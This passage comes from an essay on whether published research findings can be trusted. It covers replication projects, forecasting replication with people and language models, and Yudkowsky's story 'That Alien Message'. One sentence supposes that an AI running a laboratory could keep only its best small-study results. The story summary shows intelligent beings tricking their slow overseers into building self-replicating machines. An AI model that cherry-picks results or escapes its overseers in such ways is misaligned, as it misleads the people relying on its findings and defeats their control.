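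In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007), Ioannidis wrote that his estimates of the chance that a finding is true ranged from 0.1% to 85% depending on the type of research, and that even without bias most findings from outside large or randomised studies would probably be false. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, addressed another weakness, his assumption that an effect is either absent or of one standard size. They simulated fields with effects of many sizes and counted a finding as true if the real effect was large enough to matter. For a good randomised trial with even starting odds, the estimate fell from 85% to between 76% and 84%, and estimates for weaker kinds of study mostly stayed below 50%. But their simulations use his assumptions about bias and starting odds, so they can't show how common false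 findings are, and researchers had to repeat studies to find out.

### What people found when they repeated the studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), by the Open Science Collaboration, is the best-known attempt to measure how often published results replicate. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 volumes of three psychology journals. Each team asked the original authors for materials and comments on its plan, and registered the plan publicly before starting. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications found them. The average effect, measured as a correlation (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

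In cancer biology, Bayer had reported that it could confirm 25% of the promising studies it tried to repeat, and Amgen 11%, but neither company published enough detail for anyone to check why the rates were so low. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) openly repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers and compared 158 effects. Of the positive effects they could test statistically, 43% were again significant in the same direction, whereas they would have expected about 87% if the original results had been accurate. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. However, 79% of the positive effects pointed in the same direction as before, compared with 50% expected by chance.

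By a stricter test that combined several measures, original null results replicated more often than positive ones (12 of 15, compared with 39 of 97). We would expect this if journals prefer positive results, but null results are also easier to repeat because a poorly run experiment tends to find no effect.

In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) pointed out that the project leaves other questions about preclinical research open, including how often it fails to recommend effective treatments for clinical testing. But false positives can also have serious consequences. Errington and colleagues report that the ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 100 potential drugs in a type of mouse in which earlier researchers had reported benefits, and found that none worked. Eight of those drugs had failed in clinical trials with thousands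 of patients. An LLM searching the earlier mouse papers for a treatment would have found plenty of apparent support for recommending these drugs.

The largest body of evidence comes from SCORE, a programme on the credibility of research in the social and behavioural sciences. The US defence research agency DARPA funded it, and 865 researchers took part. In the main replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Counting each paper once, 49% replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. Another 40% gave a null result, and 10% gave a significant result with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications,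 so the typical share of variation between people that was explained fell from about 6% to about 1%.

These figures include some decline that would have happened even in an honest literature, because the replicators chose only positive claims, and a positive result is more likely than a negative one to be an overestimate. To gauge how selective the literature already was, Tyner and colleagues extracted every claim from 200 papers and estimated that 90% were significant. They also tried to limit failures due to chance. The typical replication had over 99% power to detect an effect of the size reported in the original paper. If the real effect was less than half as large, the power was lower, and some of the failures may be real effects that the replication missed.

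Other SCORE teams tested the papers without collecting new data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to repeat the original calculations on the original data, which they could get for only 144 of 600 papers. They tested 143 papers, rebuilding some of the datasets from their sources, and reproduced the published figures exactly for 54% and at least approximately for 74%. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the figures were at least approximately reproduced for 91% of papers when both data and code were available, but for 38% when the analysts had to rebuild the data.

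Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five independent analysts and asked them to test the same claim in whatever way they thought best. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the paper. The conclusions varied less. 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. A paper normally reports one analysis, so readers can't see how much another competent analyst's result would have differed.

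### Why reading more papers need not help

Over a large number of papers, chance errors cancel out, but errors that all point in the same direction don't. Suppose that hundreds of teams test the treatment that raises test scores by 0.3 standard deviations, each using groups of 20, and publish only significant benefits. About one team in seven would get such a result, so 100 published papers would represent roughly 700 studies. The published effects would average about 0.8, and a conventional meta-analysis, which is a statistical average of many studies, would give an estimate of 0.8 plus or minus about 0.06. A reader would be much more confident in this estimate than in the result of one paper, but it would still be more than twice the true effect.

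The number of unpublished attempts also affects how likely it is that a published effect exists at all. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, extended Ioannidis's formula to repeated studies. If one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, and the studies have 80% power, a hypothesis with at least three significant results out of ten studies is 90% likely to be true. With at least three out of fifty, the probability is only 18%. Someone who has three significant papers but doesn't know how many other teams tested the hypothesis can't tell which figure applies. The calculation assumes unbiased studies, and they warn that replication helps only if people report all the results.

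*Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) compares published meta-analyses of 15 psychological effects with large replications of the same effects. Several laboratories ran each replication together, with the analysis fixed in advance and the results published whatever they were. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the 15 effects, and the meta-analysis gave an effect almost three times as large on average. Three statistical corrections for publication bias did little to improve the meta-analyses' estimates.

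Publication bias may not explain the whole gap. Lewis and colleagues argued in 2022 that the gap remains unexplained, and that differences between the original studies and the replications may have affected the results. For example, a replication team that uses one standard procedure in every laboratory might have picked a version of the experiment that works poorly. Still, someone who had read every paper in the meta-analyses would have predicted the results of the large replications badly.

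Research on ego depletion shows how this can happen over two decades. In 1998 Baumeister and colleagues put students in a room with fresh chocolate biscuits and told some of them to eat only radishes. The radish eaters gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who could eat the chocolate kept trying for about 19. The psychologists concluded that self-control draws on a limited resource, which resisting the biscuits had used up. Many other researchers got similar results with different tasks. In 2010 Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and estimated an effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. Most careful readers at the time would have considered the effect established.

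The first serious doubts came from reading the published studies. In 2014 Carter and McCullough reanalysed the same collection and noticed that small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as happens when small studies are published only if they find an effect. After correcting for this, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Other psychologists replied that the correction methods could not settle the matter, because their results depend on what one assumes about the missing studies. So 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with an agreed procedure. In 2016 they reported an effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

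Baumeister objected that the computer task in that project was a bad way to tire people's self-control. Vohs, who had long worked with him on the theory, then led a test with different tasks in 36 laboratories, with 3,531 people. In 2021 her team reported an effect of 0.06, again not significantly different from zero. A defender can still say that a stronger task would work, but 0.62 is no longer credible as a general estimate. The sceptical readers of 2014 were right to doubt it, but it took new data to show this.

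### Missing results in chemistry

The large replication projects covered psychology, the social sciences and cancer biology, where effects are often small and people or animals vary a lot. A chemist who reports a new crystal usually has a much clearer result. The chemistry literature can still mislead, because chemists seldom publish reactions that didn't work.

In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Raccuglia and colleagues called failed reactions "dark" reactions. They copied thousands of reactions, including the failures, from old laboratory notebooks and trained a program to predict which conditions would produce crystals of one family of compounds. When they tried organic ingredients new to the laboratory, the program's suggestions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the chemists' choices. A program can't learn the boundary between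 success and failure from a collection that contains only successes. Someone had already observed the failed reactions, so typing up the notebooks was enough to recover them.

Even laboratory notebooks have no data on reactions that nobody tried. Jia and colleagues, in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), looked at the amines that chemists had used to make a class of metal oxides, and found that 17% of the amines accounted for 79% of the reported compounds. A reader can't tell from the published compounds whether the popular amines work better or chemists tend to use what other chemists have used. The team ran 548 reactions with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions, and found that an amine's popularity had no bearing on whether a reaction succeeded. Programs trained on this small random set also made better predictions than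 programs trained on larger sets of reactions that people had chosen.

Both papers cover narrow areas of inorganic chemistry, so the exact figures may not apply to drugs or batteries. However, researchers who don't make metal oxides also follow habit and neglect failures.

### What the failures count against

A published finding is still worth much more than a guess. If all of SCORE's claims had been false, about one in forty would have replicated by chance, but about half did. In the worked example of Ioannidis's formula, one positive study raises a hypothesis's chance of being true from 10% to 53%, a large gain for someone deciding what to test next.

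The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest comes from pooling the original and new data, so any bias in the original also affects the pooled result. The lowest requires the original effect size to fall within the replication's 95% interval, so a real effect that was half the published size could count as a failure. By the usual measure, the rates in six disciplines ranged from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but there were only 13 education papers, and differences that large could easily be due to chance. None of these rates should be applied to findings such as the melting points of metals.

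A careful reader can partly correct for the unreliability of published findings. The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence, such as a very low *p*-value, was a better predictor of successful replication than the researchers' experience. Neves and colleagues found in simulations that published *p*-values tend to be lower in fields where more of the findings are true, so a reader can use them to estimate how trustworthy a field is. Someone who halved every published effect in psychology would probably be closer to the truth on average. But it took replications to show how large the discount should be, and an average discount doesn't identify which findings are false. People can predict that from the text of a paper with some success, though far from perfectly.

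Unreliable findings are a more serious problem when an argument depends on several papers. If five independent findings each have an even chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. If each has a 95% chance, as in the worked example after one good replication, it is 77%. An unreliable literature is therefore a bigger problem for a machine that builds long chains of reasoning from published findings than for a doctor who looks up one result.

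Many of the papers that failed to replicate reported experiments, including the radish study and the cancer studies, which is a more awkward problem for the sceptic. An AI that controlled a laboratory could produce the same kind of false finding if it ran many small studies and kept the best results. The replications were better evidence because they were larger, and the researchers fixed the analysis in advance and published whatever they found. In 2015 Brian Nosek, one of the leaders of the psychology project, described it as science correcting itself, as The Psychologist reported. An LLM that reads the later papers on ego depletion can benefit from that correction as easily as a psychologist can.

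Replication doesn't always require a new experiment. For 66 of the 164 papers in SCORE, Tyner and colleagues used existing data that had played no part in the original study, and 51% of those papers replicated, compared with 48% when they collected new data. A machine with access to such data could do the same if somebody had already measured the right thing. The replication still wouldn't establish whether the original interpretation was correct, because both studies can use the same faulty measure or fail to rule out the same alternative explanation.

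## Judging findings and predicting results from text

About half of the social-science claims that SCORE retested failed to replicate, but a reader who could tell which ones would need much less new data. A reader who could also predict the results of experiments that nobody has reported might fill some of the gaps in the literature. Researchers have tested people and machines on both tasks by comparing their predictions with the results of real studies.

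### Scoring a forecast

A plain count of right answers ignores confidence, so a forecaster who gives a claim a 51% chance of replicating gets the same credit as one who gives it 99%. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score. They write the outcome as 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't, subtract it from the forecast probability, square the difference, and average the squares over all the claims. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, because every answer is off by 0.5. That requires no reading, so anyone who takes forecasts that score above 0.25 at face value would be better off assuming 50% for every claim.

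Suppose that four people judge the same ten claims, and that five of the claims replicate:

| Forecasts | Claims on the right side of 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | none | 0.25 |
| 80% for five, 20% for five | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| 60% for five, 40% for five | 6 of 10 | 0.24 |
| 90% for five, 10% for five | 6 of 10 | 0.33 |

The person who answers 60% and 40% knows as much as the person who answers 90% and 10%, since both are right about six claims, but the first is better calibrated. Three of the five claims that each person rated more likely to replicate did so, which fits a rating of 60% but is far too few for 90%. The penalty for overconfidence makes the 90% and 10% forecasts score worse than a constant 50%.

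Useful forecasts need discrimination as well as calibration, which means giving higher probabilities to the claims that replicate than to the ones that don't. The person who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half of the claims did replicate, but the answers are no help in choosing between claims. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

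### People and programs that predict replication

Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020) describes an early success in predicting replication from text. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi had a program count which words appeared next to each other in two million scientific abstracts. They then trained it on the full text of 96 psychology papers, 60% of which had failed to replicate. They removed the sample sizes and statistics and kept only the prose, because they suspected that scientists write differently when they doubt a result. On hundreds of papers it had not seen, the program predicted the outcome correctly 65% to 78% of the time.

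That was close to the record of prediction markets, in which scientists buy and sell bets on whether a study will replicate and the price serves as a forecast. The markets had been right 71% to 85% of the time, but they took months, while the program took minutes per paper. Uzzi called the work very preliminary, and his team could not tell which patterns the program was using. But a paper's wording does seem to carry some information about whether it will replicate. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* controlled for many other facts about each paper, including its subfield and statistical power, and still found that adding the text improved predictions.

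SCORE tested the idea on a larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues, reports human forecasts for 3,000 papers from two projects. Replication Markets ran paid surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. The markets' predictions were correct for 76% of claims by their best measure and 73% by the median measure, compared with 78% and 68% for repliCATS. Both had a median AUC of 0.76.

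These percentages come from only 37 replications, so even the median figure for the markets has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. However, The New York Times (2026) reported that SCORE's experts were also right about three-quarters of the time in a set of 132 replications. People who know the field and read a claim carefully can evidently predict replication much better than chance.

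Three AI systems developed for SCORE did worse (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*). One was a prediction market with bots as the traders. The developers had many expert judgements but few replication results, and they designed the systems to predict what experts would think of a claim. The spread of the systems' forecasts roughly matched the spread of the experts' judgements, but the systems could not separate the claims that replicated from the ones that didn't. The project began in 2019, so this failure is only weak evidence about the LLMs of 2026, but it raises doubts about how far the earlier success with psychology papers would extend to other fields.

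### How much a *p*-value reveals

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, forecast replications from the original *p*-value alone. They used the published results in a field to estimate how common true effects of various sizes are. From that they calculated how often a finding with a given *p*-value would be significant again, in the same direction, if somebody repeated the study with the same number of participants. When they adjusted the calculation to actual replications in economics, psychology and social science, their forecasts had a lower average squared error than prediction markets.

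The forecasts gave a result with a *p*-value of 0.05 a 10% to 25% chance of replicating, depending on the field. In experimental economics, the chance was 25% at a *p*-value of 0.05 and 40% at 0.01, and a finding needed a *p*-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance. Only about one in six findings met that standard. Many just-significant findings overestimate real but smaller effects, which a study of the same size will usually miss, so a low chance of replicating doesn't mean that most of these findings are false.

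Publication bias doesn't ruin such a calculation. Suppose researchers produce 100 findings with a *p*-value of exactly 0.04, and 30 of them reflect sizeable effects. If journals reject four-fifths of findings with that *p*-value, whatever effect lies behind them, about 20 will be published, and about 6 of those will reflect sizeable effects. The share is still 30%. Publication bias changes how many findings with each *p*-value are published, but not the share of them that reflect sizeable effects. This assumes that journals select on the *p*-value alone and that authors calculated it honestly. The calculation isn't honest if an author tries several analyses until one gives a *p*-value below 0.05.

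This is the strongest support so far for judging findings by reading, because it shows that how much to discount published findings can be calculated, at least roughly, from the findings themselves. But the calculation relies on assumptions about how true effects are distributed, and Vu and Faridani needed the replications to check it. They could not reject perfect calibration of their forecasts, although the replication projects were small enough that they could have missed moderate errors.

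### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, has since run a public competition for automated forecasts. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round. The organisers gave ten teams hundreds of earlier replication results to learn from, and then 132 social-science claims whose outcomes were still secret. One claim was that people who perceived more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time. For each claim, the teams received the statement, information about the article, and the effect size and *p*-value if available. They returned a probability that the claim would replicate.

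Every team beat random numbers, which on average give a Brier score of 0.33, but none beat a constant 50%. The teams had *p*-values for many claims, so this is a poor result, and at least some of them would have done better to trust their own systems less. The next two rounds went better:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
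| Teams whose best entry beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | about 45 points | 32 points |

Accounts of the second round differ slightly. The Center for Open Science reported that all the teams beat the baseline, while the abstract of a preprint on the first two rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, says that nearly all the models did. This is probably because teams could enter more than one model, and every team's best model beat the baseline but a few of the others did not. Choosing each team's best model after seeing the results also makes the teams look somewhat better than they would have to someone who had to pick a model beforehand.

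The improvement was moderate. Median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. That accuracy is still below the three-quarters that SCORE's human experts reached, though on different sets of claims. About 78% of the claims the teams rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest. The organisers want models to score consistently below 0.20 before they consider automated forecasts a workable way to assess research.

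Between the first and second rounds, the organisers released the outcomes of the first 132 claims, and the teams could train on them. Seven new teams also joined, so it isn't clear how much of the programs' improvement at judging papers came from the extra data. Any improvement that did come from it was possible because hundreds of scientists had repeated studies.

In the third round, the claims came from research on health behaviour rather than from SCORE. Of the claims the teams rated highest, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest, so the forecasts still discriminated fairly well. Calibration was worse, as claims given very high probabilities replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggested that the teams had got used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. That can't explain much, because forecasts that are ten points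 too high on average add only 0.01 (0.1²) to the Brier score. Chance may well have played a part too, since there were only 41 claims.

None of this tests LLMs specifically, because teams could use any automated method, including LLMs, LLM agents and older machine-learning methods, and the organisers' accounts of the three rounds do not identify which entries used which methods.

### Language models as judges of papers

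Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested LLMs directly by having them answer in place of the participants, rather than asking them whether a study would replicate. In one of the original experiments, people were more willing to travel 20 minutes to save $20 on a cheap item than on an expensive one. The researchers put such questions to a model 1,000 times per condition. If its answers showed the published effect, they counted that as a prediction that the study would replicate with people.

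They reported F1 scores of up to 77% for this method. F1 combines the share of studies marked as replicable that really were with the share of replicable studies that the model found. There were only 14 studies, and the model with this score gave usable answers for 11 of them. Its results imply that seven of the 11 had replicated with people, so marking every study as replicable would have scored 78%. The replications were also published in 2018, long before the models were trained, so some of the models may have been trained on text about them.

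Retracted papers should be easier to identify, because a journal has already announced that they should not be relied on. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three LLMs the titles and abstracts of 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. He chose papers that had received a lot of attention on social media, to maximize the chance that the models' training data included news of the retractions. The models ran offline, so they couldn't look anything up.

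The models identified between 12% and 18% of the retracted papers and answered that the rest had not been retracted. Even when an answer was right, the explanation was often wrong. For a paper that claimed superconductivity at nearly room temperature, one model gave data fabrication as a reason, but the journal's notice raised different concerns. The models gave only 55 false alarms in tens of thousands of answers about the full text of papers in good standing. So they had retained some information about retractions, but their answers seldom reflected it when a paper had been retracted. The prompt may be partly responsible, because the models often answered that the abstract contained no sign of a retraction, which was not the question.

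Thelwall also asked the models whether papers contained clear errors in their methods. One model flagged such errors in 97% to 100% of the papers from every journal he tried, and the others flagged them in most papers. When he checked some of these claims by hand, a few were correct but trivial and others were wrong. Flagging nearly every paper doesn't help a reader decide which to trust. The three models were not the strongest available, and an LLM with web access could look up a retraction in seconds, but only after somebody else had found the problem.

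### Predicting results that nobody has reported

Judging a published claim means answering yes or no about a result that has already been reported. Predicting the result of a new experiment is closer to what the people Kelly criticised have in mind, since a model that could do it reliably would make some experiments unnecessary. Two tests of this ability have given very different results.

Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* describes BrainBench, a test released in 2024 by researchers led by a team at University College London. Experts took abstracts of neuroscience papers, kept the background and methods, and changed the results into something plausible but incorrect. LLMs and neuroscientists then had to pick the real abstract from each pair. Fifteen LLMs chose correctly 81% of the time on average, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%. Neuroscientists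 who rated themselves most expert in the topic reached 66%. An LLM that the team trained further on neuroscience papers reached 86%.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 LLMs on 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology. Experts took the tasks from papers published after March 2025, so that the answers would not be in the models' training data, and the researchers turned off web search. Each task described the experimental setup and the measurements and asked for the outcome. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts working on tasks in their own specialities got about 20%.

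Much of the gap comes from the form of the questions. Guessing would score 50% on BrainBench but about 12% on SciPredict. Only 40% of SciPredict's tasks were multiple choice, with three or four options. The others asked for a written explanation that satisfied an expert's marking scheme or a number within an acceptable range, and guessing would almost never get those right.

A rough correction for guessing makes the figures easier to compare. Suppose that people and models either know an answer or guess at random. Then 81% on BrainBench corresponds to knowing 62% of the answers and guessing the rest, and the neuroscientists' 63% corresponds to knowing 26%. On SciPredict, the best model would know about 16% and the experts about 9%. Knowledge comes in degrees, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that guessing explains much, but not all, of the difference between the two tests. The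 tests also covered different fields, and SciPredict's questions were meant to be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones.

The models also did different things in the two tests. In BrainBench, the researchers measured how well the model predicted the text of each version of an abstract and counted the better-predicted version as its choice, rather than asking it a question in words. This method suits a system trained to predict text. It also means that a model can succeed by recognising that a result is typical, without being able to come up with the result itself. Bradley Love, the senior researcher, concluded that much of science follows existing patterns and wondered whether scientists were being adventurous enough.

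For deciding which experiments to run, the more important difference may be in calibration. SciPredict's human experts rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on tasks they considered impossible to predict, and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore act only on the predictions that the experts considered feasible, but it could not use the models' ratings in the same way. The models did, however, do better on the tasks that the human experts rated as predictable.

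In BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more often right when they were more confident. But BrainBench measured confidence by the difference in surprise between the two abstracts, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model might contain useful information about its uncertainty that its self-ratings don't reflect. Stronger models have since replaced the ones Sehwag and colleagues tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so current systems may do better than 26%.

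Background facts that experts selected from earlier papers raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points. When the models had to write their own background notes first, most did worse than with no notes. Better recall of the literature would therefore help a little on these tasks, but knowing which parts mattered was harder.

In both tests, the correct answer was whatever the original researchers reported, which makes success hard to interpret in fields where many reports are wrong. In 2012, a model that had read the ego-depletion literature would probably have picked out the next positive abstract easily. That answer would have been correct by BrainBench's standard, even though the effect later shrank to almost nothing. A model can therefore get better at predicting published results without improving as much at predicting the results of careful experiments.

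### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Machine learning avoids some of these difficulties. Experiments run on a computer, often in minutes, so researchers can check results themselves instead of trusting a paper. The code also specifies the setup completely, so tacit knowledge matters much less than it did for the laser builders.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that earlier researchers mostly asked LLMs which of two ideas would do better, and that the LLMs chose correctly more often than chance but far from always. For research ideas, models trained further on the outcomes of past experiments did best. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether current models could also predict how much an idea would help or hurt.

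They took eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds from photographs and estimating taxi fares. For each, they started with a working program of middling quality. They had LLMs propose 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half meant to look sensible but make it worse. The LLMs then made the changes and ran the programs. Separately, the researchers showed five models the original code, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. After excluding failed runs, they had 269 changes to analyse.

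| Model | Variation in outcomes explained (*R*²) | Direction of change predicted correctly | Expected gain from the top-ranked idea, as a share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column comes from a simple statistical model in which the share is the square root of *R*². It shows why a mediocre predictor can still be valuable. Claude Opus 5.5 explained only half of the variation, but somebody who ran only its top-ranked idea could expect 70% of the best idea's improvement over the average idea. That could save a lot of computing if each run takes a week.

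The predictions were much less reliable for some tasks than for others. Claude Opus 5.5's *R*² was 0.94 for recognising abusive comments but 0.39 for recognising dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change meant to make the program worse. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop in the score, but the score rose by a large amount. Models also sometimes misjudged their own proposals. The score improved for 88% of the ideas that Claude Fable 5.1 meant as improvements, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3.

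More thinking helped the stronger models. Claude Opus 5.5's *R*² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, although the margins of error overlap. The two weakest models gained little. So some of the relevant information was already in the code and in what the best models had learned, and extra reasoning helped them use it. Even at the highest setting, about half of the variation remained unexplained. Part of that may have been noise that no predictor could have anticipated, because the researchers ran each idea only once.

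All five models underestimated how much the changes mattered. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LLMs overestimated the size of effects in social-science experiments. A model that had learned from inflated published effects would tend to make that mistake, but there could be other reasons for it.

The Kaggle tasks are also a fairly easy case. They are small and come from past public competitions, and the models may have read discussions of what worked. Bansal and colleagues did not test predictions about training large language models, where a run can take months and a good forecast would be far more useful. They concluded that predictions can already help people choose which ideas to test, but can't yet replace the tests.

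### What a prediction is worth

Forecasts of this quality are useful when there are more candidates than anyone can test. Suppose a research group wants to build on 26 of the 130 claims in the second round of the replication challenge. It could expect about 14 to replicate if it chose at random, and about 20 if it chose the 26 top-rated claims. That is a big improvement for very little money, but about six of the 26 would still fail, and the group couldn't tell from the forecasts which ones.

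A group that ranked ideas by forecast and always dropped the lowest-rated ones would also miss some real findings, since about a third of the claims that the teams rated lowest did replicate. Some of the missed findings might be the most interesting, because a result that doesn't fit the existing pattern is hard to predict from the literature. A forecaster who relied on medical opinion in 1986 would probably have ranked encainide and flecainide among the more promising ways to prevent sudden death.

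A test can also change what is reasonable to believe much more than a forecast does. In experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimated that a finding with a *p*-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A successful replication of the same size lowers that chance to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%, because small studies often miss real effects. A single new study may therefore settle little, particularly if it is no bigger than the first, and a good forecaster can work out in advance whether it is likely to be worth the money.

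But the forecaster's reliability is an empirical question. The second-round results of the challenge gave good reason to trust a forecast of 90%. In the third round, the health-behaviour claims with forecasts that high replicated much less often, which nobody could have known until other researchers had collected the data.

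## How much thinking can draw from fixed evidence

Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the results of machine-learning experiments better when it had more time to think, even without new data. This is consistent with Premise 3, that reasoning adds no observations, because the premise doesn't limit how much a better reasoner could conclude from existing ones. Some writers think such a reasoner could conclude an enormous amount, and the best-known case for that view is a short story.

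### The alien message

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one every second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The flickers turn out to be a binary message aimed at Earth. The message stops after 4,194,304 bits, which take about a month and a half to arrive.

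Scientists find that the bits form a grid of 256 rows, with 512 groups of 32 bits in each row. Neighbouring groups are similar, as they would be in a picture. After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a simple program that repeatedly updates each cell of a grid according to the state of its neighbours. To guard against theories that only fit the data they were built on, people show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

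Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and none of the leading automaton theories. The third grid forces physicists to make major revisions to the laws of motion they had guessed, and later grids look much as expected. Eventually the humans work out that the senders are slow and not very bright. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access, read a few alien physics papers, solve the alien version of protein folding, and trick somebody into mixing vials whose contents will grow into tiny machines. The aliens experience all this as three days.

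Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He accepts that one extra bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability. But this limit is generous, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers could pick out one hypothesis from about a million (2²⁰), and the first grid has more than four million bits. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, in which a reasoner considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, and adjusts the weights with each new bit. It would take infinite computing power, so Yudkowsky uses it only as a standard of comparison.

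A story can't show how much anyone could really infer. This one also depends on new data more than its moral suggests. Physicists think about the first grid for ten years without ruling out the automaton theory, then rule it out when 128 new bits arrive. At the end, the humans learn from the aliens' experiments and use the aliens' laboratories. The story supports drawing more from each observation better than it supports doing without new observations.

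### Three frames of a falling apple

The most disputed claim in Yudkowsky's essay is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity "as a hypothesis" by the third frame. He claimed only that the AI would be directly considering the theory, perhaps while still favoring Newton's mechanics, and not that three frames would establish it. He added that the AI might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends. One of his reasons was that mathematicians often invent tools before anyone needs them, as Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later used.

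In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied to a stronger claim. He took Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would think Newton's law of gravitation very likely after three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have meant only that the AI would come up with the equations, but he thought this wouldn't count as deduction, since a monkey with a typewriter could write them down.

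An AI watching a video of a moving apple could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the other. From this, the AI could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would let it tell whether the apple's speed was changing. After that, each frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A better camera won't necessarily help either, because even a 400-megapixel picture shows nothing of the apple if the lens is covered.

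Three frames may not be enough even to test whether the acceleration is constant. Any three heights measured at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration, so evidence that the acceleration varies would require at least four frames.

Newton's law is the much more specific claim that every mass attracts every other mass with a force that is proportional to both masses and weakens with the square of the distance. A video of two apples falling side by side would, if anything, be evidence against this, because they move towards the ground and not visibly towards each other. They do attract each other, but the force is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To measure such a force in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. In titotal's view, nobody could do this kind of experiment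 by accident.

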